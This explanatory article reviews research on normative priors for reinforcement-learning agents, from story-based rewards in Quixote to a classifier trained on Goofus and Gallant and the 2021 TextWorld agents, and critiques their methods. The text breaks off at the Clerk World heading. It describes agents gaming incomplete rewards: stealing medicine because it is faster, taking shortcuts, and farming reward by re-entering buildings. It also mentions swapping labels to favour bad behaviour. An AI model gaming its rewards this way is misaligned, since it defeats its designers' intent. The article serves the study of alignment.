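# Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents with a Normative Prior

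## From stories to a classifier of acceptable behaviour, 2016 to 2020

A normative prior is a model that biases an artificial agent toward the behaviour a given society expects. Researchers train it separately from the agent's task, before the agent starts on that task. The idea comes from work on value alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue only goals that benefit people or at least do them no harm. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) tested one in three small text games. Their agents learned from both the reward each game gave for progress on its task and a text classifier's rating of how acceptable each action was. The classifier had learned what is acceptable from *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic strip about one character who behaves badly and another who behaves well.

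In this work, behaviour is normative if it conforms to what a society expects and non-normative if it departs from that. Al Nahian and colleagues class their approach as descriptive ethics because it takes as its standard what a specified group of people expects, without judging whether those expectations are right. They focus on norms partly because words like "ethics" and "values" are so ambiguous. They argue that writing the norms down as rules would not work, since an open world has infinitely many bad outcomes and an agent can follow every listed rule while defeating the rules' purpose. The norms therefore have to be learned, and from 2016 on the researchers proposed learning them from stories.

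### An agent sent to fetch medicine

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Whoever writes the reward therefore defines the task, even where they overlooked something.

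*Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) uses a small grid world, Pharmacy World, to show how an incomplete reward can encourage stealing. The grid has a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy, and the agent has to bring home medicine, preferably the strong kind. A person would get a prescription, withdraw money and pay. The agent can do that too, but it can also steal the money or the drugs. If the agent is rewarded only for getting the strong drugs, stealing looks best because it takes the fewest actions.

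Reinforcement learning methods usually discount future rewards by a factor γ, so a reward r that arrives after n steps counts as γⁿr. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth about 5.9 if it comes after five steps and about 2.1 if it comes after fifteen. Because queuing delays the reward and theft carries no penalty, the agent can learn to steal simply because it is faster.

Harrison and Riedl trained their agent with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

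Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches, and α sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate. Once the estimates converge, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q. The formula doesn't distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of earning r, so r itself has to reflect that distinction.

### Quixote

Quixote, a system Harrison and Riedl developed at Georgia Tech, derives an agent's reward from stories. People describe how an errand normally goes, and the agent earns reward for doing things in one of the orders they describe. An older Georgia Tech system, Scheherazade, does the first half of the job. It collects plain accounts of the same event from many people, in short sentences with one verb each, and groups sentences that mean roughly the same thing into a single plot event. According to DARPA, the US defence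 research agency that helped fund Quixote, Scheherazade can handle any topic on which people broadly agree about the main events, even if they disagree about the order.

The result is a plot graph, which Harrison and Riedl write as G = ⟨E, P, M⟩. E is the set of events. P is the set of precedence relations, such as going to the pharmacy before buying anything there. M is the set of pairs of events that never occur in the same story, such as getting a prescription from the doctor and failing to get one. Some events may be optional. The graph represents many stories compactly, and Quixote expands it into a trajectory tree, in which every path from the root to a leaf is one complete permissible sequence.

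The agent's position in this tree becomes part of its state, so an event earns a reward only when it moves the story forward. Stories contain many repeatable actions, such as entering a building, and without this restriction an agent rewarded for every entrance could collect rewards forever by walking in and out.

Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph for Pharmacy World by hand instead of crowdsourcing it. The graph yielded 213 stories and a tree of 827 nodes. For each new event in the tree, the agent received a reward of 10 multiplied by the event's importance, defined as the share of stories that contain it. An event found in half of the stories would therefore earn 5. Every other state gave a reward of −1. They set the discount factor γ to 1, so delay did not reduce the value of later rewards, and the small penalty encouraged the agent to finish quickly.

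After 200,000 practice runs, the agent never stole. It went to the clinic for an examination, withdrew money at the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. Examinations in this world fail a quarter of the time. If the first one failed, the agent tried the doctor's office after the bank, and if that failed too, it bought the weak drugs, which need no prescription. Harrison and Riedl report no comparison with an agent that lacked the story reward, so the example's claim that such an agent would steal is a sound prediction rather than a measured result. They chose the value of 10 because it worked, and expected it to be specific to this world.

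Later that year, Harrison and Riedl (2016) applied the full pipeline to real crowdsourced text in *Learning From Stories*. They used 60 accounts of a bank robbery that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had written for the Scheherazade project. The characters were a robber named John, a teller named Sally and the police, with 97 possible actions between them. Cleaning and recombining the stories produced about 350,000 plots, most of them the same events in slightly different orders.

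Quixote then had to work out which sentence in a story corresponds to which action in the game. It turns each sentence and each action label into a vector by adding up word vectors, and measures how close an event E is to an action A by averaging over the event's n sentences:

sim(E, A) = (1/n) Σ cos(e, A), summed over the sentences e in E

Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. An event and an action match if their similarity is above a chosen threshold, and Quixote drops any event that matches no action. An action that advances the plot gets a reward of 2, weighted by the similarity, and any other action gets −1.

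Without stories, the characters took shortcuts. When the reward was for reaching any ending, the police arrested John before he touched the money. When it was for John leaving with the cash, he opened the register, took the money and left without dealing with anyone. With stories, and with matches the researchers picked by hand, the characters acted out a recognisable robbery. Automatic matching was less reliable. A strict threshold of 0.8 left three plots, none of which involved the police. A loose threshold of 0.6 left 2,936, and John kept showing Sally his gun because the software had matched that action to many unrelated events.

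### The trouble with villains

Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, argues that stories are a good source of norms because the protagonists of a culture's fiction act out its values, from the mundane (eating at a restaurant) to the extreme (saving the world), and there is no user manual for humanity that could be scanned into a computer instead. Those values are mostly tacit, but people can pass them on in stories without spelling them out and without special training. A story can also describe what a character is thinking, which a demonstration cannot.

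On Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), the radio host Ira Flatow pointed out to Riedl that stories are also full of people behaving terribly. A machine trained on television, he said, would learn that life is mostly shooting. Riedl answered that machine learning picks up the most frequent signals, and antiheroes are a small minority of everything a society has written. He added that villains tend to come to a bad end, so a system could in principle learn that their conduct leads to bad outcomes.

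In Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, Riedl goes further and objects to leaving the antiheroes out. He argues that anyone who curates the stories claims to know better than the whole of society what is right, and that more data makes it easier to find the average behaviour. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno says in the same article that filtering is unavoidable, because somebody makes a judgement at every point in building such a system.

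The frequency argument is weaker than it sounds, for a reason given in Riedl's own paper from that month. Writers leave out what everybody knows, so ordinary behaviour such as standing quietly in line rarely appears in print. A news report of a bank robbery contains the details that set it apart from other robberies, and Riedl suggests that all stories interesting enough to tell are outliers. If so, how common a behaviour is in stories is a poor guide to how common it is in life.

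Quixote did not use the bad-end argument either. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a press release, describes an agent that earns rewards for acting like the protagonist and not like the antagonist. In the bank example, however, the protagonist is the robber. The story that Harrison and Riedl print ends with John's conviction, but the reward function still rewards each step of the crime that advances the plot. They counted behaviour as successful if it matched some plot in the collection, so an armed robbery passes. Quixote learns how people say an activity usually goes, which, for an errand to the pharmacy, happens to coincide with good manners.

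By commissioning typical stories, the researchers could ask for the dull everyday steps that published authors skip. But every new task needed its own set of stories from paid workers, its own plot graph and its own matching of events to actions, and this problem ended the line of work. At a National Academies event, Riedl described collections of stories on a single topic as useful but difficult to create. Four researchers, including Harrison and Riedl, later gave cost as the drawback of the crowdsourced stories and looked for existing text that was already labelled.

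### Goofus, Gallant and the classifier

The labelled examples came from *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip that has run for decades in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. The strip shows two characters in the same everyday situation, where Gallant behaves properly and Goofus improperly. It is meant to teach children norms that most authors assume their readers already know, and each character's name also serves as a label for the behaviour shown.

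Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, took 1,387 sentences from the 1995 to 2017 *Goofus and Gallant* strips, leaving out older strips because manners have changed. They labelled everything Gallant does as normative and everything Goofus does as non-normative, and replaced both names with pronouns so that a model could not use the names to predict the labels. They used half the sentences for training and half for testing.

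They compared four kinds of neural network. Two were older designs, a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions, and a deep pyramid convolutional network (DPCNN), originally built to detect sentiment. The other two, BERT and XLNet, were transformers that had already learned general patterns of English from large amounts of text and needed only a short round of further training on the comic. The later papers call the resulting classifier the GG model. For any sentence it produces two raw scores, or logits, one for "normative" and one for "non-normative". They can be any positive or negative number, and the usual way to turn them into a probability is

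P(normative) = exp(L_norm) / [ exp(L_norm) + exp(L_non) ]

BERT-GG correctly labelled 90.8% of sentences in the unseen half of the comic, and XLNet-GG 84.6%. Before training on the strip, they scored 61.4% and 60.6%, so most of the skill came from Goofus and Gallant. Twenty human raters scored 81.8%.

The gap between BERT-GG's 90.8% and the raters' 81.8% measures how well the model learned the conventions of one comic strip, and doesn't show that it judges behaviour better than people do. The correct answer in this test is the name of the character who performed the action, and BERT-GG was trained on nearly 700 labelled examples of how the strip depicts each character, while the raters were given none. The raters also answered a slightly different question, whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, because the researchers used the same protocol as for their other texts. When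 raters called a sentence normative they were right 92.5% of the time, but they missed about 23% of Gallant's good deeds, perhaps because they found such a considerate child a little surprising.

### Does it work on other texts?

Frazier and colleagues tested whether their prior carried over to situations outside its training data, using two very different sources. The first was *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for fiction writers that lists 1,462 plot points, such as a debtor forging a friend's name. They removed the overtly racist and misogynistic ones and kept 900. The second was a set of fan-written plot summaries of science fiction like *Star Wars* and *Doctor Who*, from which they picked 800 events by hand. Five American crowd workers judged each item.

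They then removed the items on which the workers disagreed, keeping a *Plotto* item if at most one worker dissented and a science-fiction item only if all five agreed. This removed 38% of the *Plotto* items and 44% of the science-fiction items, leaving 555 and 445. The transfer scores therefore apply only to items on which the workers mostly or fully agreed.

In the table below, the zero-shot columns give the trained model's accuracy on the new text with no further training, and the columns beside them give its accuracy after training on labelled examples from that text. The last row gives the score of a classifier that always answers with the more common label. This score is not in the paper, but it follows from the precision and recall that Frazier and colleagues report.

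| Accuracy (%) | Comic | *Plotto*, zero-shot | *Plotto*, extra training | Sci-fi, zero-shot | Sci-fi, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 68.7 | 63.6 | 73.7 | 51.1 | 64.1 |
| DPCNN | 75.4 | 52.5 | 74.8 | 52.1 | 64.6 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 65.0 | 87.4 |
| XLNet | 84.6 | 54.3 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 83.9 |
| Always the commoner label | about 51 | about 74.5 | about 74.5 | about 63 | about 63 |

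BERT-GG's 74.1% on *Plotto* is the best zero-shot score there, and Frazier and colleagues take it as evidence of a strong prior. But roughly three quarters of the *Plotto* items carry the same label, so a program that always gave that label would do just as well without reading the text. BERT-GG does pick up some signal from the text, but not a lot. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for answers unrelated to the truth and 1 for perfect ones, is 0.338.

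XLNet-GG does better on science fiction, where it beats the constant answer by about ten points. The ranking of the two networks also reverses between datasets, with XLNet-GG falling to 54.3% on *Plotto* and BERT-GG to 65.0% on science fiction. Someone with a new task and no labels couldn't know which network to trust. Extra training helps both a great deal, but it needs labels from the new task, and a prior is supposed to make those unnecessary.

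The literature has not always distinguished zero-shot results from results after extra training. Al Nahian and colleagues credit the 2019 classifier with 83% and 85% on zero-shot transfer, but the best zero-shot accuracies in the 2019 preprint are 74.1% and 73.1%. The models reach 83.8% on *Plotto* only after extra training, and no transfer accuracy in the preprint comes to 85%. The abstract of the conference version, *Learning Norms from Stories* (2020), gives no figures, and its phrase "little to no additional training" covers both conditions. Unless the published tables differ from the preprint's, 74.1% and 73.1% are the correct figures for zero-shot transfer.

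Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that the norms are Western, and specifically American. They say that anyone with a similarly labelled collection from another society could retrain the model, though they do not name one. They also acknowledge that the classifier sees only one sentence at a time, while the acceptability of an act often depends on what came before it. Taking a bag from a stranger can be theft or help, depending on the previous sentence. This is a serious gap for reinforcement learning, where agents act in long sequences.

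The labels are also crude, since everything Gallant does is labelled right and everything Goofus does is labelled wrong. Harrison's (2024) workshop slides on extracting morals from comics list "Black and White Morality" as an issue.

Frazier and colleagues also list misuse as a limitation, because swapping the two labels would produce a model that favours bad behaviour. They suggest that further demonstrations of good conduct might correct an agent with such a prior before it settled on a policy, but they did not test this. As an example of misuse, they say somebody could push GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, toward trolling. Peng and co-authors (2020) instead used the classifier to fine-tune GPT-2 toward better behaviour, and Al Nahian and colleagues report that the model then wrote less non-normative text.

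## How the 2021 agents combine task reward and norms

Frazier and colleagues suggested that their classifier could steer an agent toward acceptable behaviour, but they had only run it on sentences. To try it on an agent, Al Nahian and colleagues needed games in which good conduct can conflict with a high score, a way to turn each move into a sentence, and a rule for combining the classifier's output with the game's reward.

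### Three small games

Al Nahian and colleagues built the games with a Python library for text-based games that Côté, Kádár and colleagues introduced in *TextWorld* (2018). In a text game such as *Zork* (1980), the player reads a description of a room, types a command like "open mailbox" and reads what happened. Only a tiny fraction of possible word strings do anything, so typing commands is very hard for a learning agent. Al Nahian and colleagues used a TextWorld option that lets the agent pick from a list of the commands that work at that moment. Their agents also recognise where they are from the name of the room and the people and objects in it, so they don't have to learn to read.

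Playground World is the closest of the three games to the comic strip. The agent is on a sports team getting ready to play, and it has to collect its gear, put it on, join the team meeting and then go out to the playground. Joining the meeting earns a large reward, and the other steps earn small ones. The agent can also help its teammates, pay attention in the meeting or interrupt people. None of these acts affects the reward, so an agent that follows reward alone has no incentive to be kind or rude.

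In Superhero World, as in Pharmacy World, where stealing was quicker than paying, the harmful route is shorter. The agent must find out about a bank robbery and then stop it. It earns a small reward for each part and another of the same size at the end. It can beat the informant or ask politely, and it can shoot the robber or persuade the robber to surrender. The violent and peaceful routes earn the same reward, but the researchers made the violent one shorter, so discounting favours it. The agent fails if it goes to the wrong bank or lets the robber escape. The comic strip contains no superheroes or bank robberies, so the classifier is also applied to unfamiliar material.

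In Clerk World, the agent works in a small post office with ten forms scattered around. Stamping a form earns a small reward, and finishing the job, which requires stamping only some of the forms, earns a larger one. The agent can also "aid" or "ask" a customer or coworker, but each time it does, one form chosen at random stops giving a reward when stamped. This represents the time the favour took. None of the agent's possible actions is plainly bad, but it can't both help people and get the full score. In Superhero World, by contrast, the agent can get the full score by taking the peaceful route.

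Al Nahian and colleagues describe the rewards only as small or large, so the worked examples below use invented values.

### One step of play

Suppose the clerk is standing next to a customer and holding a form. TextWorld supplies a description of the room, the agent's inventory, facts about nearby objects (such as an open drawer) and the game's response to the previous command. It also lists the commands that currently work, which might include "go west", "stamp" and "aid".

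Commands this short give a text classifier little information. The researchers recruited 50 workers on Mechanical Turk to write longer versions, because if the researchers had written them, they could have biased the results by describing some actions warmly and others harshly. Each worker saw a setting, a character's role and a command, and wrote a phrase describing how someone in that role would carry it out. The researchers call these phrases action elaborations. They discarded incomplete answers and randomly chose three elaborations for each action. During play, the software draws one of the three with equal probability each time it needs one.

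In the paper's example, the character is a shopper in a grocery aisle and the command is "Eat carrot". The worker wrote, "He ate the carrot but it was gross." The worker added the unpleasant taste, and the classifier scores the whole sentence, including that detail. The elaborations stay the same whatever has happened in the game, and the classifier learns nothing during play, so it contributes only three fixed pairs of scores per action.

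Each pair consists of the GG model's two logits, L_norm and L_nonnorm. The difference L_norm − L_nonnorm determines the classifier's probability that the sentence is normative. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%, 0.5 gives 62%, and −1 gives 27%.

The agent itself learns by advantage actor-critic, or A2C, which uses two neural networks. The actor gives each available command, a, a logit L_a. The softmax formula, which is the classifier's probability formula extended to any number of options, turns these logits into probabilities π(a). The agent then draws a command at random with those probabilities. The critic estimates how much reward to expect, and the difference between the actual outcome and that expectation is the advantage, A. Training then adjusts the actor's weights θ:

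Δθ = α A(s, a) ∇ log π(a)

Here α is the step size, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction to change the weights to make command a more likely. The agent becomes more likely to choose the command again in that state if it turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. The game's reward affects the actor only through A. The researchers could therefore add the classifier by changing either the reward or the logits the agent uses to choose commands.

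### Changing the reward

Two of the agents, GG-pos and GG-mix, choose a command as usual. The classifier then scores its elaboration, and the agent learns from a changed reward R in place of the game's own reward, R_env:

GG-pos: R = R_env × L_norm

GG-mix: R = R_env × (L_norm − L_nonnorm)

If stamping a form earns a task reward of 1 and the classifier's logits are 1.5 for normative and −0.5 for non-normative, GG-pos receives 1.5 and GG-mix receives 2. If the non-normative logit, L_nonnorm, is the larger one, the GG-mix reward turns negative, and the agent learns to avoid an action the game rewards.

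Unlike GG-mix, GG-pos uses only the normative logit, which means little without the other logit. The logit pairs (3, 1) and (1, −1) both correspond to 88% normative, yet GG-pos triples the reward for the first pair and leaves it unchanged for the second. Al Nahian and colleagues state that GG-pos will always receive more reward per step than GG-mix. For a positive game reward, that is true only if L_nonnorm is above zero, which it isn't in the stamping example.

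A more serious problem with both rules is that they multiply TextWorld's reward, so the classifier's scores have no effect on R on any step where that reward is zero. Côté and colleagues estimate that even an agent playing a typical text game perfectly gets one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps.

In Playground World, helping a teammate earns no reward from the game, so it earns none under GG-pos or GG-mix either, however highly the classifier rates it. Interrupting a teammate brings no penalty for the same reason. In Clerk World, helping a customer earns no immediate reward and forfeits the reward for a form later, and no classifier score can make up for that loss. If these agents do help anyone, they didn't learn to do so directly from the changed reward.

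Superhero World suits the two rules better because the violent and peaceful routes both end in a reward. If shooting the robber completes the job, GG-mix can turn that reward into a penalty while still rewarding a surrender. Multiplying can therefore shift an agent from one rewarded route to another, but it can't encourage actions that the game doesn't reward.

GG-mix would also give the wrong reward in a game with penalties. Quixote, for example, gave its agent −1 for each step that didn't advance the story. GG-mix would turn that −1 into a reward of +1 on any step whose classifier difference is −1.

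The paper's prose instead describes a sum. The abstract refers to a task reward "plus a normative behavior reward", and the later explanation of Clerk World adds a normative reward to the game's. If the agent received such a sum, say R_env + λ(L_norm − L_nonnorm) with a weight λ, then a helpful act with L_norm − L_nonnorm = 2 would earn 2λ even where the game gave no reward. A large enough λ could make up for the lost form. It could also teach the agent to help the same customer endlessly, much like the agent that Quixote had to stop from walking in and out of buildings for reward.

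Al Nahian and colleagues recognize that sums are hard to tune, and they warn that adding rewards can produce an agent that neither behaves well nor finishes its task. They present their third agent as an improvement on summing, but none of the three rules they print is a sum. Either their code differed from the equations or their wording is imprecise, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which.

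They also tried a fourth approach, which changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. They based it on the method of Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, who were fine-tuning GPT-2. There, the loss for a generated sentence s is

loss(s) = ℓ(s) × [1 + ρβ(1 − C(s))]

where ℓ(s) is the usual loss averaged over the words, and C(s) is 1 if the classifier labels the sentence normative and 0 if not. The strength of the penalty is ρ, and β shrinks it by 0.05 with each round of training. Peng and colleagues report that this reduced GPT-2's non-normative text by 27 to 61%, depending on the dataset. The game agents trained in a similar way generally struggled to converge, meaning that they did not settle on a stable policy. Al Nahian and colleagues print neither their version of the formula nor any scores for it.

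### Changing the choice of action

The third agent, GG-shaped, keeps the game's reward and changes the action preferences instead. This is called policy shaping, and it began as a way for people to teach agents. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), considered a person who watches an agent play and labels its actions right or wrong. The usual practice was to turn those labels into rewards, which requires choosing how many points a "right" is worth. In their comparison, the best value was 100 in a tiny version of Pac-Man and 1 in a tiny version of Frogger.

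Griffith and colleagues instead treated each label as evidence about which action is best. Suppose the person is correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is a good one is then

C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C at 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this comes to about 94%. From such estimates they built a second policy, π_F, based only on the feedback, and multiplied it by the policy π_R that the agent had learned from reward:

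π ∝ π_R × π_F

The sign ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1.

The tests of policy shaping used a simulated teacher and a scale where 0 is the agent without advice and 1 is the best possible result. When the teacher commented on every action and was always correct, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while turning the comments into rewards scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher commented half the time and was correct 80% of the time, policy shaping still did better in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but slightly worse in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17).

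Al Nahian and colleagues also cite *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (Lin, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that policy shaping works with deep neural networks. In that system, an agent searches for an object in a copy of Minecraft. At each step, a component called the arbiter selects a random move, the network's move or the adviser's move, without multiplying any probabilities. As the network's error falls, the arbiter requests advice less often.

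The advice in both of these systems served the same goal as the reward, so an agent that learned the game well enough could do without the advice. Griffith and colleagues justify multiplying the two policies as the best way to combine independent evidence about which action is optimal. But a normative prior provides evidence about a different question, and in Clerk World it is meant to conflict with the reward even after the agent has mastered the job. The 2013 argument for multiplying therefore doesn't apply here, though multiplying might still work well in practice.

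GG-shaped does multiply, but it multiplies logits. Before each choice, the classifier scores an elaboration of every available command, and the actor's logit for each command changes to

L′_a = L_a × (L_norm − L_nonnorm)

The agent then samples its command from the new logits. Because the classifier now influences the choice of command itself, it can make a helpful action more likely even when that action earns no task reward. GG-pos and GG-mix cannot do this directly.

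Negative logits cause the trouble. Suppose the available commands are help, stamp and harm, with classifier differences of 2, 0.5 and −1. The table shows the probabilities for three sets of actor logits. These come from putting invented numbers into the preprint's equation and are not results it reports. The last column follows the 2013 approach and multiplies the actor's probabilities by the classifier's (88%, 62% and 27%), then rescales the products.

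| Actor logits (help, stamp, harm) | Actor alone | GG-shaped as printed | Probabilities multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1 | 21%, 58%, 21% | 71%, 26%, 4% | 31%, 60%, 9% |
| −1, 2, −1 | 5%, 91%, 5% | 2%, 49%, 49% | 6%, 92%, 2% |
| −1, 0, −1 | 21%, 58%, 21% | 4%, 26%, 71% | 31%, 60%, 9% |

With logits of 1, 2 and 1, the printed rule works as intended. Help rises from 21% to 71%, and harm falls from 21% to 4%. With logits of −1, 2 and −1, harm rises from 5% to 49% and help falls to 2%. Harm becomes more likely because the rule multiplies the actor's logit of −1 by a classifier difference of −1, which gives +1. Help also has a negative logit, and the classifier's high rating makes it more negative.

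The logits in the last row of the table are those of the first row with 2 subtracted from each. The actor's probabilities are identical in both rows because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of adding 1,000 to every preference, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The two actors therefore behave identically before GG-shaped's multiplication, but after it, one helps 71% of the time and the other does harm 71% of the time.

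Multiplying probabilities avoids this because probabilities are never negative, so a higher rating always counts in an action's favour. The equivalent for logits is to add them, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Al Nahian and colleagues list two changes to earlier policy shaping: the advice comes from a classifier, and the learner is A2C. They don't mention switching from multiplying probabilities to multiplying logits, or say how they handled negative actor logits. Their code may have kept the logits positive, but a network's final layer doesn't normally do that by itself.

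It is also unclear whether the training step uses the changed probabilities or the actor's original ones. If it uses the changed ones, the actor can learn to undo the shaping. When the game rewards a command that has a negative classifier difference, ordinary training pushes the command's logit below zero, because the two minus signs then cancel and the command becomes more likely. If the training step uses the original probabilities, the actor learns from choices that a different policy made, and the A2C formula doesn't correct for that.

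Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that scaling the classifier's output would adjust how strongly GG-shaped favours normative actions. Under the printed equation, scaling it to zero would make every logit zero, so the agent would choose among its commands at random instead of behaving like the ordinary A2C agent.

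## What the 2021 experiments found

Al Nahian and colleagues trained four agents in each world: GG-pos, GG-mix, GG-shaped and a baseline, an ordinary A2C agent that learned only from the game's reward. They trained each agent five times per world and averaged the results. Each run lasted 4,000 episodes in Playground World, 2,500 in Superhero World and 1,000 in Clerk World. An episode is one attempt at the game, limited to 100 commands in the first two worlds and 50 in Clerk World. The numbers below come from the 2021 preprint and may differ from those in the journal version, published in 2024 in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* (volume 5, pages 3350 to 3361).

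### How the researchers counted normative actions

The agents compute their rewards differently, so a higher total for one of them wouldn't mean that it played better. The researchers tracked the game's own reward instead, along with the share of normative actions:

n_norm / (n_norm + n_task)

Here n_task counts the actions in the shortest way to finish the main quest. In Clerk World these are moving, taking and stamping. n_norm counts the normative actions, which are all the others the game allows except those that make the quest fail. The agents never receive these labels.

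Taken literally, this definition is far too broad. Interrupting a teammate in Playground World is not on the shortest route and doesn't end the quest, so it would count as normative. Waiting would count too, so an agent that waited twice for every three useful steps would score 40%. The researchers may well have labelled the commands more sensibly, but they don't list the labels.

Part of the trouble is that the measure and the classifier each have only two categories, neither of which is for neutral actions. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, set out a standard distinction from philosophy: "good" and "bad" come in degrees and leave room for neutral acts, while "right" and "wrong" do neither. Playground World needs a neutral category because it is designed so that an agent can finish the quest with neutral actions only.

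### How the classifier scored the commands

The preprint lists the GG model's scores for 36 commands, averaged over the sentences that crowd workers wrote to describe them. The table below shows about half of the commands, sorted by the difference between the two scores.

| Command | Normative score | Non-normative score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| take off gear | 0.354 | 0.187 | +0.167 |
| help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | +0.163 |
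| take money | 0.360 | 0.205 | +0.155 |
| avoid meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 | +0.148 |
| annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | +0.127 |
| pay attention | 0.331 | 0.208 | +0.123 |
| make fun others | 0.324 | 0.202 | +0.122 |
| aid | 0.360 | 0.250 | +0.110 |
| join meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 | +0.090 |
| stamp | 0.361 | 0.271 | +0.090 |
| give money | 0.325 | 0.244 | +0.081 |
| ask informant | 0.333 | 0.294 | +0.039 |
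| shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | +0.035 |
| prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | +0.015 |
| beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| go north | 0.274 | 0.310 | −0.036 |
| go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

These scores are poor. Only five of the 36 commands lean non-normative: "beat informant" and walking north, south, east or west. Walking south scores worse than beating the informant. The most normative command is "take off gear", just ahead of "help teammates", and taking money scores better than giving it.

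The scores barely separate rude from considerate social commands in Playground World, though these should have been easy to tell apart because that world resembles the comic strip on which the classifier trained. "Avoid meeting" scores better than "join meeting", and annoying the teammates scores the same as paying attention. The five plainly rude commands (annoying, mocking and interrupting people, and avoiding or ignoring the meeting) have an average difference of 0.12, compared with 0.13 for helping teammates, paying attention and sharing ideas.

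It's also unclear what the numbers represent. The preprint calls them normalized probabilities, but the two probabilities for a yes-or-no question should add up to 1, and the pair for "aid" adds up to 0.61. Averaging over several sentences wouldn't explain the shortfall. The sign and rough order of the differences are probably safe to use, but their exact size is not.

Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the flat scores to the crowd workers' wording. The workers seldom used charged language for actions that would be expected to prompt it, such as shooting the robbers, but sometimes used it for vague commands such as "go", "wait" and "look". A description of going north received the highest non-normative score of any single sentence, 0.471.

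Whatever the cause, the agents receive only these scores, so a classifier that rates mockery about as highly as paying attention can't train an agent to prefer one to the other. It can still steer the agent away from beating the informant, but it can also make almost any command look better than walking.

### Playground World

All four agents learned to collect the full task reward. The baseline also learned that the optional social actions were unnecessary, but GG-pos and GG-shaped kept taking them and settled at about 40% normative actions. They could do this and still collect the full reward because the optional actions did not reduce it.

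GG-shaped multiplies its preference for each command by the classifier's output, which is favourable for nearly everything except walking. The scores suggest that this raises the agent's preference for optional commands as a group, the rude ones almost as much as the kind ones. A share of 40% could therefore come from an agent that helps its teammates or from one that also mocks them and takes its gear off again.

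GG-pos is harder to explain, because the reward printed in the paper gives it nothing for helping a teammate. If the code added a normative reward, as some of the paper's prose implies, any optional action with a positive logit would earn a reward, including mockery. Or perhaps GG-pos was just slower to stop taking pointless actions, because the reward for the same task step varied with the description the software picked each time.

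The preprint doesn't report a fairly easy control that could have separated these possibilities, which is to train an agent with the same scores shuffled at random among the commands. If that agent had also reached 40%, the result would not have depended on which score the classifier gave each command.

### Superhero World

The evidence is better for this world. Its quest has both a violent and a peaceful solution, so the researchers changed the measure here and compared the number of normative actions with the number of non-normative ones. This removes most of the problem with the wide definition.

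All the agents again reached the maximum task reward. The baseline learned to favour the violent route, which was shorter. GG-pos and GG-mix took the peaceful route almost exclusively. GG-shaped chose normative actions more than half the time, but not consistently.

Al Nahian and colleagues attribute GG-shaped's inconsistency to the wording of the action descriptions. The classifier misclassifies some descriptions of peaceful actions, so the same command moves up or down the ranking depending on which sentence is drawn. Their scores for "prompt surrender" support this explanation. The highest non-normative score of any sentence (0.359) exceeds the highest normative score (0.338), so at least one sentence about persuading the robber must lean non-normative.

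GG-pos and GG-mix still worked, though, despite receiving the same faulty sentences. This is probably because they receive the classifier's output as a reward, and a learner averages out noise in the reward over thousands of episodes. GG-shaped applies a new classifier output to each choice, so a faulty sentence distorts that choice immediately. The rule as printed also reverses the effect of the classifier's output whenever the actor's logit is negative, which could add to the inconsistency.

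The third experiment tested the effect of wording. The researchers trained GG-mix separately with each of three sets of descriptions. They show results only for Superhero World, where two of the sets produced an agent that strongly preferred peaceful actions. With the other set, the agent mixed peaceful and violent actions because the classifier had scored some of the descriptions the wrong way round.

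The agent behaved differently when only the sentences changed and the game, the reward and the learning method stayed the same. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the classifier affects the agent's behavior at all. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the method, because shooting a robber is the same act however a Mechanical Turk worker phrases it.

The crowd workers described how a character would carry out a command, but nobody asked them whether it was acceptable. The classifier judged that from their descriptions, and its judgments agreed with the researchers' labels. This doesn't support the researchers' further conclusion that their labels generally agree with the workers when most of the descriptions are considered.

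On the average scores, asking the informant ranks above beating him, but shooting the robbers (+0.035) ranks above prompting a surrender (+0.015) and is also quicker. An agent that followed those averages would question the informant without violence and then shoot the robbers, but GG-pos and GG-mix reportedly did not behave this way. They trained on raw logits, which might rank the commands differently from the normalized scores, or other commands such as "call police" (+0.109) may have made up the difference. The preprint doesn't discuss this discrepancy.

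### Clerk World

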